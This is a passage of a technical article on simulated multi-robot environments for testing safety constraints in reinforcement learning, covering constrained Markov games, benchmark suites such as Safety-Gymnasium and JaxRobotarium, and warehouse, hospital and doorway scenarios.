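# Simulated multi-robot environments as tests of safety constraints in reinforcement learning

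## What a multi-robot safety test consists of

In a multi-robot safety test for reinforcement learning, a team of robots learns a task by trial and error, usually in a computer simulation, while researchers count how often the robots break a safety rule, such as a ban on collisions with other robots, people or shelves. Engineers need to know whether robots will follow such rules before using learned controllers in a warehouse or hospital, and a low count in simulation is often the first evidence that they will.

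### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone programming its behaviour directly. An agent, the learning decision-maker and usually one robot, acts in short time steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a laser scan or its own position, and picks an action, such as a wheel speed. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is high when the task goes well. The policy, typically a neural network, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success or a time limit, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

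The training program runs repeated episodes and adjusts the policy to make actions followed by a high return more likely. Early on, the policy is close to random, and the program makes a bad action less likely only after the agent has taken it.

In a small example, two delivery robots start at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one of them, and each has to reach the other end. Halfway along, the wall has a recess with room for one robot, so one has to pull in to let the other pass. This situation is familiar in real buildings. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes the same blockage between a robot and a person in a hospital corridor, and *Learning Perceptual Hallucination for Multi-Robot Navigation in Narrow Hallways* (Park, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) notes that two robots with ordinary navigation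 software may turn round to look for another route, or collide.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) represents this kind of encounter as a grid of cells that a learning program can work with. The table follows that design, except that the environment returns a collision as a separate number, the cost, instead of subtracting 1 from the reward as Müller does.

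| Element | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| State | The positions of both robots, the walls, the recess and the goals |
| Observation | The cells within the robot's sensor range, its own position and its goal |
| Actions | Stay, or move one cell up, right, down or left |
| Reward | 0.5 when a robot first reaches its goal; 1 to each robot when both stand on their goals at once |
| Cost | 1 to each robot involved in a collision, otherwise 0 |
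| End of episode | Both robots on their goals, or 100 steps |

When the penalty is part of the reward, a robot that collides once and then finishes the task with its partner scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get for standing still. A policy that causes collisions can therefore score higher than one that avoids them. A separate cost lets the researcher set a limit on collisions instead.

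### Several learners at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Robot A's surroundings include robot B, whose behaviour changes as it trains. Suppose B has learned to pull into the recess whenever A approaches. Driving straight on is then A's best policy, and training pushes A towards it. If a later update makes B drive straight on too, A's past experience is out of date and the same action ends in a collision. Standard single-agent methods assume that an action in a given state has the same odds of each outcome throughout training. Researchers call the failure of that assumption non-stationarity.

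One solution is to have a single controller direct all the robots. Müller's central controller receives the whole grid and picks a joint action for the team. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have about 9.8 million, and the controller needs a fast, dependable link to every robot. At the other extreme, each robot learns and acts alone. In the middle approach, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes as the most common of the three, robots learn with access to everyone's information but later act only on their own observations and permitted messages.

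The extra information often goes into a second network, the critic, which estimates how much return the team can still expect. The critic may take in the positions and actions of all the robots, while each robot's policy takes in only the information that robot will have when it works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "removed or ignored" at execution. Anything the critic learned about dangerous combinations of moves then helps the robots only to the extent that training has built it into their policies.

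### Why the trials start in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes the next state of the world from the current state and the robots' actions. Training in a simulator avoids damaging real robots. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that most safe-learning algorithms still allow some constraint violations during training, especially early on, and that a robot arm that exceeds its torque limit even once can suffer irreversible damage.

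The number of trials would be a problem even if robots could not be damaged. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained two robots to give way to each other in a corridor with two recesses. Robots with separate policies solved the task after about 20 training rounds of 200 episodes each, while robots that shared one policy needed about 300 rounds, or 60,000 episodes. The trained robots took up to 15 seconds per episode. At that pace, 60,000 episodes would take 250 hours of non-stop driving, not counting the time needed to return the robots to their starting positions. The researchers also repeated the training ten times to average out luck.

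Simulated corridors reset instantly and can run in parallel. Müller ran 20 copies of the grid on one desktop computer. Bettini and colleagues used VMAS, a simulator that can run on graphics processors. Simulators of this kind can run thousands of copies at once. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) also uses VMAS to train agents on a similar give-way task.

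Simulators also supply the shared information that centralised training needs, since they give every position exactly and without extra effort. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers typically assume a simulator is available for this training. This convenience has led researchers to draw much of their evidence from simulation. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged that most applications of reinforcement learning up to then were simulations that did not consider safety.

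### Putting a limit on danger

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, write it for a team with a common reward:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Jⁱⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱⱼ(sₜ, aⁱₜ) ] ≤ cⁱⱼ, for every agent i and every rule j.

Here π is the set of policies for the whole team, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the actions of all agents together, and aⁱₜ is agent i's action. R is the reward. Cⁱⱼ is the cost that agent i incurs under rule j, and cⁱⱼ is the budget, the most that this cost may come to on average. E is the average over the randomness in starting positions, the policies' choices and the physics. The first line maximizes expected return, and the second restricts the choice to teams that stay within every budget.

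The corridor has two agents and one rule, so there are two budgets. If each budget is 0.1 and costs are not discounted, each robot may average one collision per ten episodes. Forty-nine clean episodes followed by one with five collisions would also meet the budget, so a limit on the average does not rule out any particular crash. A stricter rule would require zero cost at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as much harder to learn, and designers often enforce it with a separate component outside the policy.

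Robots that stand still also always meet the cost budget. In the simulated corridor trials of *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025), the success rate fell to 0% when each robot treated the others as fixed obstacles, because the robots got stuck blocking one another. A cost figure therefore means little without the return or the success rate.

### Why safe robots do not add up to a safe team

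Gu, Kuba and colleagues give the example of two cars that enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either car could have crossed safely alone, so the danger comes from both crossing at once.

Separate costs for each car's choice cannot capture a crash that happens only when both cars go. Let g₁ and w₁ be the first car's costs for going and waiting, and g₂ and w₂ the second car's. If one car goes and the other waits, there is no crash, so g₁ + w₂ = 0 and w₁ + g₂ = 0. If both wait, there is also no crash, so w₁ + w₂ = 0. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives g₁ + g₂ = 0, but this is the total cost when both cars go and crash, which should be 1. Kushwaha and colleagues point out more generally that collision avoidance depends on joint configurations, and that a single agent often cannot evaluate such a rule from what it observes.

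In a constrained Markov game, each cost depends on the state of the whole world and the action of only one agent. When two robots drive into each other, the collision appears in the next state and both incur the cost. Gu and colleagues regard this as realistic because a car that runs a red light may hit nobody and still cause a hazard for others a little later.

Other researchers give the team one cost and one budget. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) does this, and illustrates the resulting difficulty with three warehouse robots carrying a large load towards an obstacle. To get past, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If training assigns all three equal blame for a collision, their corrections conflict and the team deadlocks. The same problem arises in the corridor, where one robot needs to back off and the other to drive on, but equal blame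 for a crash encourages both to back off.

### From the simulated corridor to the real one

A multi-robot safety test connects a simulated corridor to a claim about real robots through six parts: the simulated world, the written rule, the learner, the filter, the score and the physical trial.

The simulated world determines which failures are possible. In Müller's grid, a robot fills one cell and moves one cell per step, so it cannot skid, stop late or scrape a wall. The written rule then determines which events count as violations. Müller's definition of a collision includes a move into a cell that another robot is just leaving, so two robots driving one directly behind the other break the rule, although they might do no harm on a real floor. A different definition would give a different collision count for the same driving.

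The learner is the algorithm that adjusts the policies to earn reward within the budget. It works from sampled episodes, so its results apply mainly to conditions like those in training. Some tests add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action at run time and changes it if it would break a rule. Müller's experiments use a similar component, an action mask, which removes moves that would cause a collision before the policy chooses. The study therefore measures how often and how fast the robots reach their goals. A collision count of zero in such a test is evidence about the mask, and the policy might still cause collisions without it.

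The score summarizes thousands of episodes in a few figures, such as the mean cost per episode or the share of episodes without a violation. The fifty episodes above look poor by mean cost, which equals the budget, but good by the share without a violation, which is 98%.

The last part of the test is a physical trial, in which the trained policies control real robots. Bettini and colleagues ran their corridor task on two small wheeled robots, ten times with separate policies and ten times with a shared policy. In simulation, every run had finished within 15 seconds. The real robots did as well as before with separate policies, but with a shared policy they finished only five of ten runs within a minute because they kept switching which one gave way. The researchers attributed this to noisy velocity estimates. The sample is small, but it shows that a perfect simulated score can fall by half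 on hardware. The trial measured progress towards the goals rather than collisions, so it doesn't show how a safety score would change.

A central question for the method is which factors make a safety result transfer from simulation to hardware. If a team of robots stays within its cost budget in both settings, the reason may be an accurate simulator, a safety margin in the constraint, the training, or a safety filter that runs in both. A trial that changes several of these at once cannot show which ones were responsible.

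## The simulated worlds and what their robots can do to each other

General-purpose simulated testbeds for multi-agent learning differ most in whether each agent has its own body. In a split-robot task, several agents each control some joints of a single robot. In a shared-space task, separate robots move in one space and can endanger each other. Researchers use some of the same learning algorithms for both, but they cannot use a split-robot task to test whether one robot will drive into another.

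### Several agents in one body

Gu and colleagues built two suites of tasks to test their algorithms for constrained Markov games, since no shared benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed at the time. In most of the tasks, several agents each control part of one robot. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move under forces and contacts. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite extends Robosuite, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Environments in both suites return a cost along with the reward.

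A task name such as "2x4 Ant" gives the number of agents, then the number of joints each one controls. The ant is a simulated robot with eight joints, two on each of its four legs. In the Farama Foundation's version of 2x4 Ant, one agent controls the two front legs and the other controls the two back legs. At each step, an agent picks a torque (turning force) between −1 and 1 for each of its four joints. It observes its own part of the body and the torso's position and velocity. All agents in this version receive the same reward. In 4x2 Ant, four agents control two joints each.

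Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced, adds a speed limit to robots of this kind. The agents earn more reward by moving faster, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost at each step as

cost = 1 if V > V_limit, otherwise 0,

where V is the robot's current speed. Ji and colleagues set the budget at 25, so the ant may exceed the limit for an average of 25 steps per episode. Designers can divide the same robot in many ways, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page, the developers found suitable speed limits by experiment for only eight typical divisions.

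The ant's speed depends on all eight torques. If the agent at the front pushes harder, the agent at the back may have to ease off to keep the ant under the speed limit. The task therefore tests whether agents with separate policies can work together to control something that none of them controls alone. Zheng and colleagues' three warehouse robots, which carry one load together, face a similar problem.

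The agents in 2x4 Ant are parts of one robot, so they cannot approach each other at speed, block each other's route or fail to detect each other. A cost of zero means only that the ant kept to its speed limit, because the world contains no other robot it could hit.

When all the agents control one body, adding more does not necessarily increase the danger. For example, going from 2x4 Ant to 4x2 Ant doubles the number of learners but leaves the body unchanged. When separate robots share a space, each extra robot can collide with all the others. A team of n robots contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there is one pair for two robots, six for four and 45 for ten. A method that keeps many agents within a safety limit when they control a single body may therefore still fail when many robots share a floor.

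The arm tasks follow the same naming scheme. Lift, in which a robot arm picks up an object, comes in three versions: two agents with four control dimensions each, four agents with two each, or eight agents with one each. The project page of *Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite* recommends this division for training modular robots, which are made of several self-contained parts. Results from robots split among several agents apply most directly to modular robots.

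One task in the arm suite, TwoArmPegInHole, has two complete arms. Its two agents have seven control dimensions each, which corresponds to one agent per arm, so here the agents could hit each other. The project page includes a cost in each step's output but does not define it, so a low cost does not by itself show that the arms kept clear of each other.

Ji and colleagues' main comparison of multi-agent algorithms uses only the velocity tasks, so its safety figures measure only how well several agents keep one body below a speed limit.

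### Separate robots in one space

Safety-Gymnasium also contains shared-space tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal*, two robots share an arena with a red goal and a blue goal, and each has to reach the goal of its own colour. At each step, a robot receives the reward

r = β(D_last − D_now),

where D_last and D_now are its distances from its goal at the previous step and now, and β is a scaling factor. It also earns a bonus whenever it reaches the goal. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The task has three levels, which differ in their obstacles. Hazards are areas that a robot can enter at a cost, and vases are fragile objects.

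| Level | Obstacles | Area in which objects start | Listed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 × 2 units | None |
| 1 | 8 hazards, 1 vase | 3 × 3 units | Entering a hazard |
| 2 | 10 hazards, 10 vases | 4 × 4 units | Entering a hazard; touching a vase or setting it in motion |

According to the documentation, the robots at levels 1 and 2 must also avoid colliding with each other, but the listed costs cover only hazards and vases. The listed task-specific observations also omit the other robot. They consist of 64 readings from a simulated laser scanner, 16 each for the red goal, the blue goal, the hazards and the vases. Anyone who uses MultiGoal to study collisions between robots should check whether the software assigns a cost to these collisions, and log them separately if it does not.

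The simulator places robots and goals at random in MultiGoal, so the two robots may cross paths often in one episode and hardly at all in the next. In the narrow corridor described earlier, by contrast, neither robot can finish without meeting the other. A low collision count in MultiGoal could therefore come from careful driving or from few encounters, and a researcher would need to count close encounters to tell which.

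Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym is harder to classify because two agents can control separate robot hands or different parts of the same hand. It simulates pairs of dexterous hands in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. According to the project's description, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, different agents control different body parts in each pair of hands.

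Ji and colleagues include tasks of this kind in Safety-Gymnasium. A ball falls near the right hand, which has to grasp it and throw it to the left hand. The left hand then has to catch the ball and put it down at a target. In the Safety Joint version, one joint of the forefinger can turn between −20° and 20°, and each step outside the range from −10° to 10° has a cost of 1. Safety Finger adds two more joints, which can bend from 0° to 90° but have to stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. The cost is 1 whenever any of the three joints is outside its range.

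These limits protect the hand's own mechanism. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation explains that a policy may look transferable in simulation, but its excessive movements would often cause significant damage in practice. Although the hands depend on each other to complete the task, the cost measures only a danger that each could face alone. A hand that throws the ball badly, or straight at the other hand's fingers, incurs no cost as long as its forefinger stays in range.

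Safety-Gymnasium lists two further multi-agent tasks, in which a robot called FreightFranka closes a drawer or picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The developers based this robot's setting on automated warehouses, but both tasks involve handling objects rather than traffic between vehicles.

Ji and colleagues note that results from their suite may transfer only to a limited extent to complex real applications, and that the suite does not fully cover safety rules concerning people. They leave trials on physical robots to future work.

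### Simulators copied from a laboratory

Some simulators imitate a real installation. The best-known such installation in multi-robot learning is the Robotarium, a laboratory with up to 20 small wheeled robots that researchers anywhere can use remotely for free. The laboratory also provides a simulator of these robots. MARBLER, released in 2023, connects this simulator to standard software for multi-agent learning and supplies four tasks. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the simulator to run much faster and added four more tasks.

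| Scenario | Robots | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic Transport | 4 | Two "drones" observe the terrain and guide two other robots, one fast on ice and one fast on water, to a goal |
| Discovery | 4 | Two robots sense landmarks, and two others tag them |
| Material Transport | 4 | Two fast robots with small loads and two slow robots with large loads empty two depots |
| Warehouse | 4 | Red and green robots carry packages between zones of their own colour |
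| Navigation | 3 | Each robot drives to its own goal |
| Foraging | 3 | Robots of different ability levels gather at resources that may need several of them |
| Predator-Prey | 3 | The robots tag a more agile prey, which flees from the nearest of them |
| Continuous-RWARE | 3 | The robots fetch requested shelves and bring them to a drop-off zone |

The first four scenarios come from MARBLER. All eight take place on one flat floor. The Robotarium's robots are identical, so the software makes them differ, for example by letting some move further per step. Even the drones in Arctic Transport are wheeled robots that could bump into the others.

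The robots move according to the unicycle model:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

x and y give the robot's position, θ is the direction it faces, v is its forward speed and ω is its rate of turning. This kind of robot cannot slide sideways, so to get out of another robot's way it has to turn and then drive, which takes time and room. In Müller's grid, a robot can step straight into a neighbouring cell.

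In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the policy picks a waypoint, a nearby point to drive to, and a conventional controller converts it into a speed v and a turning rate ω. A safety filter then changes these commands if they would lead to a collision. The filter solves a small optimization problem to find commands that respect limits, set by control barrier functions, on how fast robots may approach an unsafe state.

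Jain and colleagues switched this filter on in all eight scenarios and gave collisions a weight of 0 in the reward, so the policies had no direct incentive to avoid them. In Navigation they also had little chance to learn how, because each robot observes only its own position and the direction and distance to its goal. All four learning algorithms finished with zero collisions in every simulated scenario, but as with Müller's action mask, this result is evidence about the filter rather than the policies. To test what the policies have learned about safety, a researcher would have to turn the collision count into a separate cost and switch the filter off, which the software allows.

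The platform's advantage is a built-in tool that packages a trained policy so that researchers can upload it and run it on the physical robots. Duckietown and the Cambridge RoboMaster platform also have real counterparts, but according to Jain and colleagues' comparison, neither guarantees collision avoidance or gives outside researchers open access to its robots.

The safety filter uses one solver in simulation and a different one on the robots, because the laboratory's system does not support Jax, the numerical software library behind the new simulator. Jain and colleagues observed that the two solvers can reach different solutions to the same problem. The simulator leaves out cameras and laser scanners, so it cannot show what happens when a robot fails to detect a neighbour.

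To compare speeds, the researchers had four simulated robots drive between random waypoints for 10,000 steps, and repeated the trial 30 times. With one of the two controllers they tried, the original Robotarium simulator took 1,425 milliseconds on average and the new one took about 9, making it about 150 times faster. The robots followed identical paths in both programs, which shows that the rewrite preserved the old simulator's behaviour, but not that either program matches the physical robots.

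Training sped up less, because updating the neural networks also takes time. On the four scenarios from MARBLER, JaxRobotarium completed up to 20 times as many training steps in the same time.

### Speed and physical detail

Faster simulation lets researchers train for longer and repeat each experiment more often. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight tasks and calculated what the margin of error in the final score would have been with fewer runs. It was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs reduced it only a little. A comparison based on two or three runs can therefore easily rank safety methods in the wrong order.

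CRAX, the benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, keeps three-dimensional physics and gains its speed by running thousands of copies of a task at once on graphics processors. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for such hardware. In their comparison on three tasks, CRAX reached about a million steps per second on two and about 340,000 on the third, which is 25 to 180 times the highest rates Safety-Gymnasium reached on the same computer. A training run of 500 million steps takes just over eight minutes of simulation at a million steps per second and about seven hours at 20,000, the top of the range for Safety-Gymnasium.

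MJX gives up some physical detail for speed. It does not yet support certain types of collision between rigid bodies that ordinary MuJoCo can compute. In a test with several robots, this could leave out some of the contacts that researchers want to count.

CRAX does not yet test safety constraints with multiple robots. Each of its eight tasks has a single agent, and Tomilin and colleagues leave multi-agent methods to future work. The costs therefore concern one robot's behavior. It incurs them by hitting obstacles or entering hazards, moving too fast, rising above a height limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving the permitted area.

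IR-SIM, a simulator for robot navigation, gains speed by simplifying the physics. It represents robots as flat shapes and registers a collision when two shapes overlap (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On a single processor core, it advances 100 robots with laser scanners by one step in about 17 milliseconds, and 1,000 robots in 178. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so the smaller scene runs about six times faster than real time, while the larger one is somewhat slower than real time. VMAS, the simulator that Bettini and colleagues used for their corridor, took 71 times as long as IR-SIM to simulate the scene with 1,000 robots.

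For robots with two driven wheels, IR-SIM uses the same unicycle equations as JaxRobotarium, in which a commanded speed takes effect at once. A real robot that travels at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs v²/2a = 0.5 metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. A robot that stops 30 centimetres from an obstacle in the simulator could therefore hit it on a real floor. Training only in such a simulator does not teach a policy to start braking early.

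Users of IR-SIM can recover some of the missing detail with optional modules that add contact forces, friction and random errors in speed. Han and colleagues also provide connections to more detailed 3D simulators and to physical robots. IR-SIM itself simulates only movement on a plane and does not model the dynamics of legged or flying robots.

IR-SIM also makes new test scenes quick to set up, because a short text file describes each one. Han and colleagues gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, thirteen written briefs for scenes with robots, obstacles and pedestrians. With instructions specific to IR-SIM, the model produced a valid scene in 95% of attempts and took 98 seconds on average. Five people who wrote the file for one of the simpler scenes needed about 20 minutes each, and three of the five files were valid. Faster scene-building could help safety testers cover unusual layouts, which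 a small fixed set of tasks leaves out.

IR-SIM can simulate many robots at once and connects to reinforcement-learning software, but Han and colleagues report training only one learning robot, which moved among five or ten scripted pedestrians. For teams, they compared existing controllers over 100 random episodes. One learned controller, RL-RVO, had collisions in 6% of episodes with five robots and 20% with ten, an effect of team size that a split-robot task cannot reveal. Doubling the team raised the number of robot pairs from 10 to 45 in an arena of the same size.

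The table compares the testbeds on the points that matter most for a claim about safety between robots.

| Testbed | Separate robots or one body | People present | Explicit cost signal | Physical twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | One body | No | Yes | No |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | One arm; two arms in TwoArmPegInHole | No | Yes | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks | One body | No | Yes, for speeding | No |
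| Safety-Gymnasium MultiGoal | Separate robots | No | Yes, listed for hazards and vases | No |
| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym | Two hands, with several agents across their parts | No | Yes, for finger joints in Safety-Gymnasium's version | No |
| Robotarium simulator and MARBLER | Separate robots | No | No | Yes, the Robotarium |
| JaxRobotarium | Separate robots | No | No, but it counts collisions | Yes, the Robotarium |
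| CRAX | One robot with one agent | No | Yes | No |
| IR-SIM | Separate robots, but training shown with one learner | Yes, scripted | No, but it records collisions | No, but it connects to physical robots |

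## Service-robot settings: warehouses, hospitals and spaces shared with people

Among the testbeds compared above, only IR-SIM includes people, and its pedestrians follow scripts. Robots in warehouses and hospitals share the floor with people who do not follow the robots' rules, and often meet them in doorways and aisles with little room to step aside. The robots also work to deadlines, so slowing down for safety can make them late. Many teams combine robots with different jobs, and some of those jobs require a robot to come close to another robot or a person. Each simulated service setting includes only some of these difficulties.

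### Warehouse grids

RWARE, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, is a grid world in which robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them to workstations and return them. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes robots that can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. Each robot observes only the 3 × 3 square of cells around it and earns a reward only for a completed delivery. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes preset warehouses ranging from 10 × 11 to 16 × 29 cells. An empty robot can drive underneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors, where it competes for space with other loaded robots. The grid contains no people, although in real warehouses of this type people take the items from the shelves at the workstations.

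Versions of RWARE handle collisions differently. The version that *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted allows at most one robot per cell, so robots can never overlap. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode as soon as two robots collide. The standard reward covers only deliveries, so researchers who want to count unsafe events must first define them.

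Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, combined constrained learning in RWARE with model checking, a technique in which a program examines every possible course of events in a formal model. Their method has five steps:

1. Build a formal model of the robots and their surroundings as a constrained Markov game.
2. Write the safety rules and task requirements in a logic that can express probabilities, and run the model checker PRISM-games to see whether the model meets them.
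3. If a requirement fails, take the counterexample that the checker produces, which is a sequence of states and actions that breaks the requirement.
4. Use the counterexample to refine the model, either by dividing states or actions more finely or by removing unsafe ones. Repeat the check until every requirement holds or no further refinement is possible.
5. Train the robots with an algorithm called SCPO. Each update raises an agent's return while keeping its expected cost within a limit. If the policy has gone over the limit, the algorithm makes an update that lowers the cost instead.

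The fourth step allows the loop to stop with a requirement still unmet, so it matters exactly what the checker confirmed. Two of the three results that Liu and Li list for two players describe a best case. The highest probability of reaching the target is 1, and the lowest expected total of the quantity that the model accumulates is 0. These results show that some strategy reaches the target and some strategy keeps the expected total at zero, but they might not be the same strategy, and the trained robots might not follow either.

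The third result gives the lowest probability of "F safe" as 1 too, where F means "at some point". The property therefore holds if the robots reach a safe state at least once, even if they crash before or after it. If the starting state counts as safe, the property holds from the start. A rule against collisions would require the state to be safe at every step, which such logics usually write with G, for "globally".

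The table gives the number of unsafe events at each stage of training for SCPO and three algorithms that, in their standard form, learn from reward alone. In independent actor-critic (IAC), each robot learns from its own experience. In shared network actor-critic (SNAC), the robots train one network together. In shared experience actor-critic (SEAC), the robots keep separate networks but also learn from each other's experience.

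| Training steps (millions) | SCPO | SEAC | SNAC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 2 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 30 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 40 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 60 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| 70 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| 80 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

The collision counts fall over time, so they cannot be running totals from the start of training. Converting them into collisions per delivery or per hour would require knowing how much driving each count covers. The baselines improve too, perhaps because robots that block each other deliver fewer shelves.

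SCPO outperforms the baselines by a large and consistent margin, but the comparison does not isolate the cause because SCPO differs from them in both its cost limit and its verified model. Separating the two effects would require training the same constrained algorithm without the model checking.

### Robots and human pickers

Larger warehouse simulations add workers with different jobs. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) trained teams in a simulator from Dematic, a warehouse automation company. Human pickers take items from the shelves and place them on vehicles, which carry completed orders to a delivery point. The researchers also released TA-RWARE, an extension of RWARE in which picking robots load storage containers onto vehicles.

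The learned part of the system has two levels. A manager agent assigns each worker to a zone of the warehouse, and the worker's own policy then chooses a location within that zone. A conventional path planner finds the shortest route there. The agents are trained to maximize the pick rate, which is the number of order lines completed per hour, and the trained teams beat several standard industry methods on this measure.

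These results concern productivity rather than safety. The objective has no separate term for danger to pickers, and the learned policies don't control how closely a vehicle passes a picker, because the path planner handles all movement. The simulated pickers also always go where their policies send them, whereas a real picker may stop to talk, take a short cut or step backwards into an aisle.

The work shows why a simple distance rule would fail in this setting. A picker and a vehicle have to meet at the same shelf at the same time, so keeping vehicles two metres away from people everywhere would stop the picking. A usable rule has to distinguish a planned meeting at low speed from an unexpected one in an aisle.

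### Hospital floors

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) simulates robot teams on inpatient floors, using records of nursing-task requests from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Some requests are known in advance and others arrive during the day. The planner decides which robot serves each request and when.

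The planner compares possible assignments by simulating the rest of the day under each one, using predicted requests. It gives the predictions less weight when recent ones have been wrong. It can reassign requests that no robot has started, and it can keep a robot waiting for a more urgent request. The robot team served nearly all requests and had shorter waiting times than teams using four simpler methods, with the largest improvement in the longest waits.

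Garces and colleagues build five kinds of limits into the planning problem:

| Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Sending a robot that cannot do the task |
| Order of visits | Delivering an item before collecting it, for example |
| Routing | Travelling between places that no route connects |
| Service windows | Serving a request outside its permitted time |
| Return at the end of the day | Leaving a robot out on the floor |

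None of these is a safety constraint in the sense of a limit on collisions, speed near people or distance from a bed. Service windows may matter for a patient's health, but they also leave the robot less time to drive carefully. Suppose a schedule allows 60 seconds for a 60-metre trip at 1 metre per second. A robot that halves its speed along a busy 20-metre stretch needs 80 seconds and may miss its window. If the planner assumes the faster travel time, careful driving will look like poor service. To test service windows and safe driving together, researchers would need to combine the request data with a simulation of people in the corridors.

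### Doorways and hallways

*SOCIALGYM 2.0* (Sprague, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) simulates robots moving through shared spaces. It includes maps of a doorway, a hallway, an intersection, a roundabout and an open space, along with floor plans of university buildings. Each robot follows a route through a network of points, and its policy only decides whether to go or stop. A conventional local planner turns this decision into movements that respect the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. Users can also add simulated pedestrians.

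*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines the difficulty of such places in terms of preferred paths, which are the paths a robot would take if it were alone. Two robots are in a social mini-game if, whichever preferred paths they choose, their bodies would overlap throughout some interval of time. At least one of them therefore has to leave its preferred path. This happens in the narrow corridor described earlier, whereas an open floor usually offers another equally good path. When the two robots' situations are identical, nothing determines which should go first, which can lead to deadlock or to both repeatedly changing their decisions, as Bettini and colleagues' physical robots did. People avoid this problem at a doorway by slightly changing their pace.

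Sprague and colleagues trained policies with three to five agents and tested them with up to ten, in 25 trials for each team size. The table shows three of their five methods. CADRL rewards an agent for reaching its goal and penalizes it for collisions, close approaches and delay. Any Order adds a reward for getting through the bottleneck. Only Local always sends the command to go.

| Setting and method | Collisions per episode | Success with 3 agents | Success with 10 agents |
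|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, CADRL | 0.00 | 28% | 0% |
| Doorway, Any Order | 0.32 | 72% | 4% |
| Doorway, Only Local | 2.32 | 48% | 0% |
| Hallway, CADRL | 0.04 | 24% | 0% |
| Hallway, Any Order | 1.00 | 44% | 0% |
| Hallway, Only Local | 2.80 | 4% | 0% |

A hospital could not use either CADRL or Any Order. CADRL has the best collision figures in both settings, but most of its teams failed to get through. Any Order was far more successful at the doorway but had about one collision every three episodes.

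As in Müller's grid, the collision penalty is part of the reward, but here time pressure makes a collision more attractive. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal and 10 points for a collision, so it scores higher by colliding and driving on than by waiting more than ten steps.

### How simulated people move

Most simulators that include pedestrians use one of two models. In the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995, a person moves as if pushed and pulled by forces:

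dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + pushes from other people + pushes from walls.

Here v is the person's velocity, v₀ is the preferred speed, e is the direction of the goal, and τ is the time the person takes to get back to the preferred speed. The first term pulls the person towards the goal. The pushes grow stronger as the distance shrinks, so the person slows down or swerves when someone comes close.

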